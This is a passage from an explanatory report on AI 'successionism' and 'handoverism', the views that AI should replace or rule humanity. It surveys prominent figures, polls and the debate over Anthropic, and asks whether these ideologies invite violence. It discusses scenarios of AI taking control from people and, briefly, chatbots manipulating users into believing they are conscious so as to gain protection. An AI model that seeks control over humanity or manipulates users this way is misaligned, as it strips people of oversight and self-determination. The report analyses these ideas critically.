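The report that Larry Page accused Musk of "speciesism" is second-hand. The physicist Max Tegmark describes in *Life 3.0* (2017) a party in Napa Valley in 2015 where Page and Musk argued about AI. As Tegmark tells it, Page thought digital life was the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution, and accused Musk of treating minds as inferior because they were made of silicon. Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk (2023) places what seems to be the same argument in 2013 and says Musk replied that he was pro-human. These accounts come from Musk and other guests rather than from Page. They agree on the gist, but they don't establish exactly what Page said or how seriously he meant it. In Tegmark's version, Page also expected things to turn out well if people let digital minds be free, which is not the same as accepting that humans might die out.

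Verdon's line about having "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" comes from a list of e/acc principles that he and a co-author published in July 2022, when he was still anonymous. The line, which contrasts e/acc with transhumanism, expresses indifference to what minds are made of. That view would permit a future without humans but is not a call for one. The same document describes only parts of e/acc, including Verdon, as post-humanist, so he was closer to successionism than the movement he founded was.

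Vox treats several famous technologists as converts. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen put e/acc thinkers on a list of "patron saints". Garry Tan, who runs the startup accelerator Y Combinator, added "e/acc" to his social media profile and invested in Verdon's company. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, posted to Verdon, "you cannot outaccelerate me." These examples show support for moving fast, though Altman may only have been joking. They don't show that any of the three would accept the end of humanity, so they aren't enough to count them as supporters of replacement.

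In June 2025 the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat asked the investor Peter Thiel whether he would prefer the human race to endure. Thiel hesitated long enough that Douthat remarked on it, then said the question contained many others. When Douthat asked again whether humanity should survive, Thiel said yes. He went on to describe a transhumanism far more radical than most, saying he wanted people to transform their hearts and minds as well as their bodies.

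In July 2025 an employee left xAI, Musk's AI company, after arguing on X that a true superintelligence would be a worthy successor to humanity, and that he would trust its judgment even if it decided to exterminate people. When another user objected that he wanted his child to live, the employee called this selfish. Musk publicly attributed the departure to "philosophical disagreements". Critics described it as a firing, which seems likely, but Musk's explanation doesn't establish who ended the job or whether the posts were the only reason. If it was a firing, someone could lose a job at a leading AI company in 2025 for openly accepting human extinction.

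Sutton went further that October than he had with Patel. The author David A. Price interviewed him for a Wall Street Journal essay on people whom Price called "cheerful apocalyptics". In the excerpt quoted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, Sutton compares AIs to children and asks whether a parent would want a button for switching off a child who misbehaved. Price then asked whether he would be at peace with AIs deciding to wipe out humanity. Sutton began his answer, "I don't think there's anything sacred about human DNA". It is hard to square this with his insistence to Patel that change should be voluntary, since people whom an AI wipes out have not volunteered. Still, being at peace with an outcome is different from wanting it. Landymore, in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, a write-up of Price's essay for the site Futurism, has a headline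 that misses this distinction. (Sutton was also speaking on the record, so there was nothing secret about it.)

The writer Ginevra Davis published the fullest recent statement of the case for replacement, *The Silicon Man*, in Arena Magazine in March 2026. She proposes that humans may exist to create a superintelligence, much as parents and immigrants prepare the way for other people. The scientist and writer Ruxandra Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, calls the essay the best account of the impulse to welcome humanity's end, and quotes its claim that "man evolved to mine the silicon". Davis's essay is partly resigned, because she thinks humans probably can't ensure that superintelligence goes well for them, but she finds meaning in the prospect anyway.

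### Musk's "biological bootloader"

Davis took her central image, the bootloader, from Musk. A bootloader is a small program that runs when a computer starts, loads the operating system, and then has no further function.

Musk has compared humanity to a bootloader for superintelligence for twelve years, and his tone has changed. On August 3, 2014, he hoped that "we're not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", but added that it was unfortunately becoming more probable that we are. On April 2, 2025, he wrote that it "increasingly appears" that humanity is a bootloader, without saying whether he thought this was bad. On October 5, 2026, he wrote in a reply that "propagating super intelligence to the stars" was "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". That post had 5.6 million views by the time the philosopher Émile Torres reproduced it in *Would the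 Singularity Foment War?* (2026).

Many people took this as Musk endorsing replacement. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote that the richest man in the world was "ready to replace humans with machines". The psychologist Geoffrey Miller thought Musk had revealed what he wanted all along. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, thought he meant that people are building a successor species. (OpenAI competes with Musk's AI company, and Musk has sued it.) Teslo writes more cautiously that Musk "seems to now have made peace with this possibility".

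The milder reading is that Musk was describing an achievement humanity could be proud of, whatever else happened to it. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) presents the post as a new version of his old warning and notes that he continued to highlight the risks of AI. Davis points out that a bootloader is not necessarily deleted after it has run. Most computers keep theirs because they need it the next time they start. In other remarks, Musk has described humans surviving. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, by Madison Mills of Axios (2026), notes that he recently repeated his view that humans will become "like pet Labradors" once superintelligence arrives. He has also backed brain implants that would give people some of a computer's abilities.

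Musk's fifteen-word post doesn't settle whether he is a successionist, because he doesn't say whether he would still call the outcome a success if humans died out. The Labrador remark suggests that he expects people to live on without being in charge. Even so, he has gone from hoping that humanity isn't a bootloader to describing how it could be a good one.

### The Worthy Successor meetings

Faggella, who does market research on AI for a living, has come closest to organizing successionists. He held a symposium called "Worthy Successor" in San Francisco in June 2025 and another in New York that September.

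The San Francisco meeting took place on a Sunday afternoon in a $30 million mansion overlooking the Golden Gate Bridge. About 100 AI researchers, philosophers and technologists came to hear talks, according to the opening of Wired's report, which the Center for Genetics and Society republished. Faggella had told the reporter that the event was "very much focused on posthuman transition" and not on AI that "eternally serves as a tool for humanity". Later summaries, such as Today's General Counsel's *AI Experts Gather to Brainstorm Humanity’s Future* (2025), take their attendance figure from Wired, so they don't confirm it independently.

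Faggella also told Wired that he was not running an advocacy group for the destruction of man. If anything, he wanted AI progress to slow down so that people could make sure it was heading in the right direction. This fits his view that most possible successors would be unworthy, and it separates him from e/acc.

The New York meeting, held at the New York Academy of Sciences, was by invitation only. Vox reporter Sigal Samuel saw people there from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and from think tanks that help shape the US government's AI policy. To attend, she had to agree to name only the keynote speakers, so readers can't check how many people came from each employer or how senior they were. Their presence also doesn't show what they or their employers think, since people go to symposiums out of curiosity, to meet other people, or to argue.

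Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, argued to the audience that AI should be a tool that allows humans to flourish. Faggella called him brave and said that this was "probably the only room in the country" where most people would disagree with him. As the host, Faggella had some reason to flatter his guests as daring, but the remark suggests that he doesn't think his own view is common.

The guests who disagreed with Carson also disagreed with each other. Samuel joined a couple of dozen of them for drinks on a hotel balcony afterwards, and found that not all of them called themselves successionists. Some were transhumanists who hoped to keep a version of humanity going. A biologist wanted AI to work out how best to merge with humans, and then to control its own evolution and ours. He expected only a select group of people to make it through. A researcher from a major AI company said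 that "on the cosmic level" he was okay with no humans surviving at all, because AIs had learned from human writing and so the human spirit would live on in them.

The biologist's plan would fail if the merger didn't work, but the researcher would be content without one. The biologist's view is arguably more worrying for people alive now, because he expected some people to be selected but did not explain who would choose them or what would happen to everyone else.

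Successionism is a current of opinion with a few well-known writers and an occasional party. Neither meeting produced an ordinary organization, and there is no membership list, dues, elected leadership or agreed program. Faggella sends the invitations, but he can't expel anyone or speak for Sutton, who reached the view by a different route. E/acc is just as loosely organized. The number of supporters is hard to estimate because the only evidence is what people say.

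### Why support for a handover is not support for extinction

In November 2026, handoverism, or support for putting an AI in charge of humanity's future, drew far more attention than successionism had. The blogger Scott Alexander, whom many people in AI safety read, had distinguished the two ideas that October in his essay *Against Against Handover*. The newsletter writer Michael Parekh (2026) summarizes the distinction in *AI: ‘Handoverism’. Who Wants to Hand AI the Keys?* A successionist wants AI to rule even if it overrides human interests. A handoverist puts human interests first but thinks AIs that share those interests might serve them best by being in charge. Alexander finds handover plausible and says almost everyone in AI safety opposes successionism.

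The most extreme of the five arrangements Alexander discusses is "God". If people had built a godlike AI and were satisfied that it was fully aligned, he would be willing to ask it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". This requires enormous trust, and Teslo reasonably asks how anyone could establish that an AI deserved it. But Alexander would be trusting the AI to look after people, not to replace them.

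Some people accept handing control to AI because they fear human extinction. Teslo quotes someone at a large AI company who told her that rule by a benevolent AI was not his preferred outcome, but that he saw no other option once superintelligence exists. He thought it "still much better" than his greatest fear, that everyone might die, so he should not be counted among people who want humans gone.

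The two views are related because humans might not be able to take control back after a complete handover, so the AI's intentions would decide whether they survived. A critic can argue that supporters of handover are accepting a higher risk of extinction than they realize. That may be right, but it is a criticism of their judgment and doesn't show that they want extinction. People who support nuclear power also accept some risk of a meltdown without wanting one.

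Popular accounts often fail to distinguish between people who want humanity to hand control to AI and people who predict that it will. On November 16 the venture capitalist Bill Gurley warned on X that many people in AI believe humanity "should—or inevitably will" give control of the world to AI. People who expect this may be horrified by it, so we can learn little about how many want it from a figure that combines the two groups.

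### Where the numbers come from

Teslo's estimate has become the standard one. She suggests that 30 to 40 percent of the AI safety community outside the AI companies holds some version of handoverism, and that the share is higher among people in core roles at those companies. She based the estimate on conversations with people in and around the companies, and had moved to San Francisco three weeks before publishing it.

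An estimate like this can show that the view isn't rare, but Teslo didn't draw a sample or put the same question to everyone. People who will discuss the fate of humanity with a writer may have stronger opinions than their colleagues. "Some version" covers both those who welcome AI rule and those who are merely resigned to it. Others tend to drop these qualifications when they repeat the number. The blogger Connor Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites it as the share of the AI safety community that supports handover, without mentioning the resigned.

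The estimate doesn't measure how many people would accept extinction. Teslo writes that successionism "doesn't seem like a popular or common position", although she has overheard people say it would be acceptable for all humans to disappear if something better took their place. She adds that most of the people she met want humanity to survive.

There is better evidence about the general public. The polling firm Blue Rose Research asked slightly more than 2,000 Americans, in a sample designed to represent the country's adults, about futures that AI companies describe as success. Teslo (2026), in *Building an unpopular world*, published the main results:

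| Position | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Oppose legal rights for AI | 72% |
| Want humans to make all major decisions | 68% |
| View an AI-run future negatively | 67% |
| Oppose a world without work | 65% |
| Reject living in a world run by superintelligent AI | 59% |
| Would push a button to stop AI from advancing | 58% |
| Want no superintelligent AI agents to exist | 45% |

A simple random sample of 2,000 people has a margin of error of about two percentage points, and a real poll's is usually somewhat larger. Most of these majorities exceed 50 percent by much more than that. Many of the other 41 percent probably had no opinion, so that figure does not measure how many people would like to live under a superintelligence. On the question about work, 65 percent were opposed, 15 percent were unsure and 20 percent were in favor.

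None of these questions was about whether it would be acceptable for humans to die out and leave the world to AI. It seems very likely that even fewer people would agree to that than to being ruled by AI, since most objections to AI rule are also objections to extinction. But the poll can't show whether the figure would be 10 percent or 1 percent, a difference of over 20 million people in a country of about 260 million adults. Polls are also unreliable at such low levels, because some respondents always answer carelessly or as a joke.

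Surveys of AI researchers have mostly measured what they expect to happen, not whether they want AI to replace humanity. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. The median respondent gave a 5 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. A researcher who put the chance at 50 percent could be a successionist or could be campaigning to ban superintelligence.

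Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, recalled that more than 5 percent of the AI professionals with whom he had discussed extinction risk argued that extinction by AI would be morally okay, and that about another 5 percent argued it would be good. This rough estimate comes closest to measuring support for successionism, but it relies on one person's memory of his own conversations, and people also argue for things in philosophical discussions that they wouldn't vote for. Even if the true share were only 1 percent, hundreds of the tens of thousands of people who do AI research would be sympathizers. That seems compatible with the turnout in San Francisco and with how few people have publicly endorsed the view.

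### What Amodei disavowed

AI companies began arguing publicly over handover in November 2026, around the time of Anthropic's stock market listing. Early that month, Altman said he wanted people to have "agency over the future". Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Ball, at OpenAI, called handover a "silent consensus" in AI safety circles, but told Mills that people who expect it don't always think it is good.

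Mills reported on November 25 that some employees at Anthropic had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Her sources were people familiar with internal discussions. She connected this view to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, through his earlier remarks:

- In a 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, he described one possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to "what the AI systems think makes sense to reward in humans". He noted that this could derive from human values.
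- In November 2024 he suggested that AI systems might come to lead scientific research, giving orders to humans and other AIs.
- In February 2026 he told the New York Times that people would want to leave "life-critical, safety-critical cases" to AI, once society had had time to adapt.

He has also said that people will often want to "stay in charge", even where an AI would decide better. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that he has often argued for human control, and that the company trains its models not to undermine human oversight.

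Amodei replied on X the same day. Newsweek editor Amanda Castro quotes him in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026) as saying, "I do not believe that we should 'surrender human free will' to AI systems". He called the suggestion absurd and wrote that neither efficiency nor security could justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *Anthropic CEO怒斥让AI接管人类意志说法荒谬，并讽刺同行全在演戏* (2026) that he also called handing governance to AI a bad idea and said the case against autocracy applies to it word for word.

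He distinguished between letting AI govern and letting it do a particular job, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also said that society may need to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds the next generation of AI. He accused his rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", because they talk about human control while selling much the same products. Axios stood by its report.

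His distinction explains most of the remarks that Mills collected. Turning over "life-critical" cases can simply mean letting a car brake by itself. The passage about the economy is harder to explain this way, because deciding what each person deserves looks more like governing than finishing a job, though he presented it as only one possibility. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that his reply didn't address his previous remarks.

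Commentators disagree about whether to believe Amodei's denial. In *Being Against Handoverism*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) found that it matches Amodei's other public statements. He also reports that the researchers Jan Leike and Boaz Barak have rejected the idea that handover is the plan. But Mowshowitz doubts that this settles much. He thinks the AI companies know that handover is deeply unwanted and have nothing better to propose. The only alternative he knows of that isn't at least as bad is not to build superintelligence. Williams rejects the denial outright. He argues that readers can reasonably infer support for handover from Amodei's writing, and that other leaders at Anthropic have been much more explicit. Parekh, for instance, lists the co-founder Tom Brown as having spoken of a "handoff" in a 2025 interview.

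Amodei has stated his position clearly, and his critics are predicting what his company's work will lead to. If Mowshowitz is right, a person could sincerely oppose handover and still help bring it about. Either way, the dispute was over who should be in control. Even Williams accuses Amodei of wanting to give an AI ultimate power, not of wanting humans to die out.

### Torres's wider count

Torres thinks the narrow count hides most of the problem. Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru coined the label TESCREAL for a group of overlapping ideologies: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Extropianism was an early form of transhumanism, singularitarians look forward to a superintelligence, and cosmists want intelligence to spread through space. Rationalism here means an online community devoted to better reasoning,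 and longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. Torres considers TESCREAL the dominant worldview of Silicon Valley.

In *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, Torres (2026) argues that most people with this worldview are pro-extinctionists, including many who reject AI successionism. Those who reject it still want posthumans to replace our species, in Torres's account, but want those posthumans to be transformed versions of themselves. Torres's examples of this group include Altman, who has said that people must merge with machines to survive, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Rationalist community who is better known for campaigning to stop superintelligence.

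Torres acknowledges that many of these people would deny wanting extinction, and calls the belief that humans and posthumans can both flourish the "coexistence view". Torres counts people who hold this view anyway, arguing that coexistence wouldn't last. In this argument, ordinary humans would soon die out because they would be useless in a world run by posthumans and would use up resources that posthumans wanted for other things.

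This is a serious worry, similar to the one about humans after a handover. But it is a prediction, and people who disagree with it do not want the predicted outcome. Torres includes Amodei while granting that he would probably never say in public that our species should die out. If we count people because of what their views might lead to, we will also count many who would fight to prevent it. The prediction is also uncertain, at least if posthumans could live off the rest of the galaxy.

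Torres is right that "successionism" doesn't cover everyone who imagines a future without biological humans. A transhumanist who hoped everyone would upload their minds would be content for *Homo sapiens* to end, and anyone who refused to upload would have good reason to worry.

The narrower estimates are much lower. Alexander claims that almost everyone in AI safety opposes successionism. In *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, David Shapiro (2026), a writer who used to believe in replacement, calls its supporters a "growing, but still small" chorus. Alexander, Shapiro and Teslo haven't counted supporters either, but they reach similar estimates despite disagreeing about much else.

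The narrow count is also better for judging whether the movement is violent. Someone who hopes to upload their own mind has given no sign of accepting anyone else's death. Including millions of mild technology enthusiasts would make the movement look much bigger and possibly safer than it is, because any violence by the few who do accept extinction would barely affect the overall rate.

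## Does the ideology call for violence?

None of the main successionist or e/acc texts tells readers to attack anyone, but few rule violence out. Their writers focus mostly on where the universe is heading and say little about what a believer may do to get it there. Sutton and Shiller are exceptions, since they want any change to be voluntary. The others leave readers to decide which means are acceptable, and their arguments could be used to support violence or to oppose it.

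### What the texts say about means

The founders of e/acc trust markets. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Jezos and bayeslord (2022) describe companies and states as "meta-organisms" that compete for resources, and capitalism as a form of intelligence that sends resources to the most useful of them. (Beff Jezos is Verdon's pseudonym, and bayeslord is also a pseudonym.) They argue that regulators can't steer such a system, because regulators see only part of it and have to rely on crude models of the rest. They recommend leaving people free to experiment, and working directly on technology that could move consciousness out of biological bodies.

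They don't discuss force at all, most likely because they were thinking about startups. One could extend their case against central control to argue against terrorism, since someone who expects to redirect civilization with a few killings understands it even less than a regulator does. But one could also use their praise of competition to excuse violence, because they give no rule about which ways of competing are out of bounds.

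Torres, in Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, quotes a 1989 article in which Moravec says he is cheerful that humanity is "in its last century" and has advice on how to "help the process along". He meant robotics research, though the wording can sound like a plot. Torres also quotes two issues of an e/acc newsletter. One answers "No" to whether e/acc wants to get rid of humans, while the other describes e/acc as not "human-centric" so long as consciousness flourishes. Torres suspects the friendlier answer is marketing. Neither answer covers what an adherent may do to people who stand in the way.

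Faggella mainly wants people to discuss what should come after humanity. He interviews scientists and philosophers on his podcast, The Trajectory. The notes to the episode *Joscha Bach* describe his "Worthy Successor" series as exploring which posthuman intelligences "deserve to steer the future beyond humanity". He has also argued that governments should coordinate so that companies and countries don't race. That would require laws and inspectors, backed by the coercive power of the state, but not violence in the sense used here.

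Faggella thinks most possible successors would be unworthy. A reader who shared that belief but lacked his restraint might attack a careless AI laboratory, seeing it as a worse enemy than the regulators usually assumed to be the target.

### "A form of murder"

The most inflammatory sentence in this literature comes from Andreessen (2023), who isn't clearly a successionist. He writes in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and that deaths an AI could have prevented, if people hadn't stopped it from existing, are "a form of murder". He wants machines to work for people, and he would like the human population to reach 50 billion or more.

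Taken literally, Andreessen's comparison of delaying AI to murder could be used to justify violence. Most legal systems let a bystander use force, sometimes deadly force, to stop a murder in progress. Suppose an AI would discover a treatment that saves 10,000 lives a year, and legislators delay the AI by six months for a safety review. On Andreessen's account, they have murdered 5,000 people, and someone who shot the legislators to prevent the delay could claim to have been defending the patients.

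The claim would fail, because defense of others requires an imminent attack and no milder way of stopping it. The patients would die of their disease, months or years later, and an opponent of the review could lobby, sue or vote. Murder also normally requires an intention to kill. Without that condition the word covers far too many people, including investors who put money into cryptocurrency when they could have put it into medical AI. (Andreessen's firm has invested heavily in cryptocurrency.)

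Fortune (2023) responded to the slogan that delaying a life-saving AI is murder by asking whether anyone was seriously calling for slower AI in science and medicine, and whether the slogan ignored the lives that AI could end. The first objection is weaker than it looks, because an open letter that March had asked laboratories to pause training of all models more powerful than GPT-4, whatever their use. The second is much stronger. If delaying a life-saving AI is murder, then releasing one that kills is also murder, and the slogan would justify attacks on AI companies as readily as attacks on their critics.

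Andreessen doesn't draw a violent conclusion himself. He says that his enemies are "not bad people" but bad ideas, and he proposes to explain to those "captured" by such ideas that their fears are unwarranted. This is condescending, but it is a plan to persuade them. He also writes, "The force experiment has been run and found wanting," just after arguing that people do things for one another out of love, for money or under force, and that love doesn't scale. He is making a case for markets over central planning there, not pledging nonviolence, although the line would fit poorly with a defense of terrorism.

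Andreessen's distinction between people and ideas is less clear than he suggests, because his list of bad ideas includes "tech ethics", "trust and safety" and "risk management", which are some people's jobs. Marcus, in *Anyone catch Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist" Manifesto?*, objects to "casting those who recognize those risks as the enemy".

Andreessen also borrows from Filippo Tommaso Marinetti, the Italian poet who wrote the *Manifesto of Futurism* in 1909 and later co-wrote the Fascist manifesto. Marinetti wanted poetry to be a violent assault on unknown forces. Andreessen replaces poetry with technology but keeps the unknown as the target, and he leaves out the passage where Marinetti glorifies war as the world's only hygiene. He still lists Marinetti among his patron saints, without mentioning his fascism.

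In context, the murder comparison is an exaggerated argument for letting companies build AI. But people rarely keep the context when they repeat a slogan, and calling something "murder" makes restraint look cowardly.

### From utopia to violence

Torres thinks accelerationism is more dangerous than other kinds of pro-extinctionism. Most philosophical pessimists and radical environmentalists who want humanity to end insist that people must choose it. Torres argues in Truthdig that the accelerationist view is "perfectly compatible" with AIs taking over against people's will, perhaps violently. On that view, people's protests don't matter if succession is the next step in cosmic evolution.

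An ideology can be compatible with violence without calling for it, however, and the violence Torres describes here would come from the machines. Sutton has written that "we should not resist" succession, which is advice to do nothing. It could be terrible advice, since it would leave the victims of a hostile AI undefended, but following it would not involve committing violence.

Arguing from successionism to violence by humans takes more steps. The first is the claim that the future after succession would be so valuable that present lives hardly count beside it. Second, humans must seem unimpressive. The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit collects examples in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), including Faggella's remark on Twitter that "dumb apes forever" would be a poor ending for life on Earth, and his wish for a being as far above man as man is above rodents. Third, anyone who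 opposes the transition must look like an obstacle to that value. Techdirt's *Effective Accelerationism Is Just Technological Authoritarianism With A Smile* argues that e/acc subordinates human dignity to a supposedly inevitable imperative, and that its supporters dismiss doubters as "decels" or "doomers". Those insults are mild by internet standards, and they mock an opinion rather than deny that its holder is human.

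Torres made a similar case against longtermism in a 2021 essay for Aeon, arguing that if the future could hold astronomical amounts of value, almost any harm in the present can seem small by comparison. The same year, Peter Singer pointed out that Marx's vision of communism as the goal of history gave Lenin and Stalin a justification for their crimes, and that the Nazis used their thousand-year Reich in the same way. The psychologist Steven Pinker had explained in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that, by utopian logic, people who stand in the way of an infinitely good utopia must be infinitely bad. Kulveit adds that practically all genocidal ideologies include a story about the inevitable course of history.

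These comparisons show that utopian reasoning can help justify mass murder, but Stalin and Hitler also had armies, secret police and groups they already hated. Other utopians have been peaceful. The Shakers, a Christian sect that flourished in nineteenth-century America, believed they were living in Christ's kingdom on Earth. They were pacifists and gave up having children, and only a handful remain.

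Calculations about how large the future could be also support violence less than they seem to. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom accepted that the future could be enormous and concluded that safety matters far more than speed. He estimated that lowering the risk of losing that future by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

Suppose a successor civilization would flourish for a billion years, and an attack would bring it forward by one year. The gain is about a billionth of the total. But the attack might also provoke a permanent ban on advanced AI, or prevent that future in some other way. If it raised the chance of losing that future by more than one in a billion, its expected harm would exceed its expected benefit, even for someone who gave present lives no weight.

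The calculation is much less reassuring if a permanent ban is already coming. The believer would then stand to lose the entire future they hope for, so the calculation would justify an assassination with even a small chance of preventing the ban, provided it didn't make a ban more likely. Only a rule against killing, like the one Shiller accepts, would then reliably stop someone who believed the rest of the ideology, and the e/acc notes don't contain such a rule.

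People who fear AI can also reason that high stakes justify violence. Someone who is certain that a laboratory is about to kill everyone has at least as strong an argument of this kind, and it doesn't require believing that machines can be happy.

### Reasons for a believer to keep the peace

In the original e/acc post, a writer called Swarthy describes technology and market forces as a power that "cannot be stopped". Anyone who believes this should see little reason to risk prison to speed up something that will happen anyway.

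Belief in inevitability doesn't always make people patient, though. Before the First World War, many Marxists agreed that capitalism was doomed. Karl Kautsky, the leading theorist of the German Social Democrats, said his party was revolutionary but did not make revolutions, and he was content to organize and wait. Lenin shared much of the theory and seized power by force. Patience depends more on whether existing institutions seem to be moving history in the direction believers want. Successionists are unusually fortunate in this respect, because some of the world's richest companies are racing to build more capable AI. A sympathizer who works for one of them or invests in it will probably do far more for the cause than an attacker could.

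A successionist also has a strong reason not to sabotage the infrastructure that AI depends on. That reason doesn't rule out attacks on people, because killing a senator or a campaigner wouldn't shut down any computers.

The political backlash would be severe in either case. In the Blue Rose poll, 58 percent of Americans said they would push a button to stop AI from advancing. A murder committed in the name of machine succession would give that majority an excellent reason to demand that politicians stop it, and would embarrass companies that have spent years insisting that AI is for people. A rational believer should see this, but lone attackers often think less carefully about consequences, and some want notoriety more than the result.

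Many successionists also want a peaceful transition for its own sake. Shiller imagines the human population shrinking gradually over generations, and Moravec wanted pensions for everyone. Someone with this view would see an attack as a betrayal of the idea, not just a tactical mistake. Sutton has been less consistent about consent, but he has never suggested that people should wipe anyone out.

Some of these reasons for restraint depend more on circumstances than others. If AI were banned, the moral objection to violence would still apply, but supporters could no longer argue that violence is unnecessary because companies are already developing AI.

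### Kulveit's account of why the idea spreads

*The Memetics of AI Successionism* asks why people would come to believe in successionism, leaving aside whether it is true. Kulveit starts with the people who build advanced AI, most of whom know the argument that machines much more capable than humans might escape human control. They keep building such machines while wanting to think of themselves as good. Conflicting beliefs like these cause a discomfort called cognitive dissonance, and he finds several other sources of it around AI: grief at becoming obsolete, dread of extinction, the wish to be on the winning side, and a habit of assuming that new technology makes life better.

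People deal with this discomfort by recombining ideas they already have. Most of the combinations don't spread, but one that relieves the discomfort is likely to, whether or not it is true. Successionism relieves much of the discomfort, because if AI is humanity's child and its rise is destiny, then the end of the human era is no longer a catastrophe and the engineer who helped bring it about is a hero. Kulveit considers this solution less common than telling oneself that the risk is low, or that it's better for the good guys to build AI first.

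Kulveit expects the pressure to be strongest among people close to the development of human-level AI, and to grow as its arrival approaches. Chatbots may add to it. Those that convince users they are conscious can gain attention and protection, and he thinks they already spread a softer version of the idea, with talk of partnership and cosmic evolution.

He calls successionist ideologies dangerous because they provide "moral cover" for evil, and he argues that the main ways to put them into practice are "force or trickery", since most people want their own children to inherit the future. This is an argument about legitimacy, and he doesn't predict that believers will take up arms. If anything, the mechanism he describes suggests that they won't, because a belief that helps engineers feel better about their work gives them no reason to quit and turn to violence. The greater danger is that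 people with real power over AI will carry on when their consciences would otherwise have stopped them.

Kulveit supports the account with quotations but gives no data on who becomes a successionist or why. The account fits some cases badly, such as that of Moravec, who published *Mind Children* in 1988, when nobody was close enough to building a superintelligence to feel guilty about it. One can also tell the same kind of story about people who fear AI, who may enjoy feeling that they alone have noticed the danger. So the account is a plausible explanation of why the idea might catch on inside AI companies, but a weaker explanation of where it came from.

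### De Garis's war between builders and opponents

Hugo de Garis, a computer scientist who spent his career trying to build artificial brains, has made the most detailed forecast of violence over succession. *The Artilect War* (de Garis, 2001) has a chapter on each side of a future conflict, and a book followed in 2005. His "artilects", or artificial intellects, would be godlike machines. In a later paper with the same title, de Garis puts their mental capacities at "trillions of trillions of times above the human level".

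He expects the conflict to develop in stages:

1. Robots and other AI products improve every year, and ordinary people notice that the gap between human and machine intelligence is closing.
2. Humanity divides over whether to go further. "Cosmists" want to build artilects and regard this almost as a religious duty. "Terrans" oppose it because artilects might exterminate humans. A third camp wants to become artilects by adding machinery to their own brains.
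3. As the machines approach human level, the Terrans decide that they can't accept even a small risk of extinction, and they attack.
4. The Cosmists have seen this coming and have armed themselves. The two sides fight late in the twenty-first century, with the weapons of that time, and billions of people die.

He arrived at billions by extending the trend in deaths from major wars since the early nineteenth century.

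The Terrans strike first because no human army could defeat artilects once they exist. They would justify killing millions of Cosmists as a way to save the whole species. Strategists call this preventive war, in which a side that expects to grow weaker attacks before it does. The Cosmists only need to be left alone, so in the best-known prediction of a war over AI succession, the people who want humans replaced don't start it.

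The Cosmists still aren't harmless in this scenario, since they knowingly risk everyone else's lives. De Garis himself has never been able to choose between the sides. In a more recent interview, summarized by the Lifeboat Foundation, he still warns of the war and is still torn between the grandeur of posthuman intelligence and its danger.

His forecast depends on two camps that are both strong enough to fight. Torres points out that almost none of the world's 8.3 billion people want a superintelligence to take over, and that enthusiasts for an AI utopia haven't thought hard about how the transition from human to AI rule would unfold. If opponents outnumber builders so heavily, they could win through elections, courts and police, without a war. The danger would come if the majority lost every vote that matters, or if one government protected its builders from everyone else. Torres predicts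 that conflict is possible but advocates only debate and persuasion.

Twenty-five years later, the camps are recognizable. Faggella's guests resemble the Cosmists, though the transhumanists among them are closer to the third camp, and there are now campaigns to ban superintelligence. But few people who build AI have publicly taken the Cosmist position. Most of their employers promise to keep humans in charge, and the two sides have mainly fought with essays, lobbyists and draft laws. De Garis predicted that his war would come late in the century, so its absence in 2026 doesn't refute him.

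## Has anyone who wants AI to replace humanity committed violence?

No successionist is known to have carried out an attack motivated, even partly, by the belief that AI should replace humanity. A search of terrorism research, incident lists, court cases and news reports up to early December 2026 found no killings, bombings, arson, plots or credible threats by successionists.

Finding no recorded case doesn't prove that none has happened. Incident lists tend to sort attacks under familiar headings such as jihadism and white supremacy, so an analyst might well file a successionist attack under "other". Police often learn a motive only if the attacker wrote something down or agrees to talk. The records that are easiest to search are mostly American and in English. A murder in the name of machine succession would probably still have made headlines around the world, given how much attention AI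 gets, but a threatening email to a campaigner might never have become public.

The search did find violence by people whom a reader could mistake for successionists. Some had joined a group that one news site described as wanting an AI takeover, one man wanted all life to end, and several had fallen in love with a chatbot or believed it was conscious.

### Six deaths linked to the Zizians

Outsiders gave the name "Zizians" to a loose circle of friends around LaSota, many of them computer scientists and about half of them trans women. The group emerged from the Rationalist scene in and around Berkeley, California. LaSota's lawyers say she avoids the name and denies that she and her friends formed a cult, according to ABC News' *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings* (2026).

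The six deaths happened in four incidents. In November 2022, several of the group were living in box trucks on Curtis Lind's land in Vallejo, California. He was about to evict them when some of them allegedly attacked him with knives and a sword (Barmann, 2026, *One of the Zizian Cult Members Has Now Been Charged With Murdering*). Lind lost an eye, but he shot and killed one of the group, Emma Borhanian. On December 31, someone shot and killed Richard and Rita Zajko in their home in Pennsylvania. Their only child, Michelle, a friend of LaSota's, turned thirty that day.

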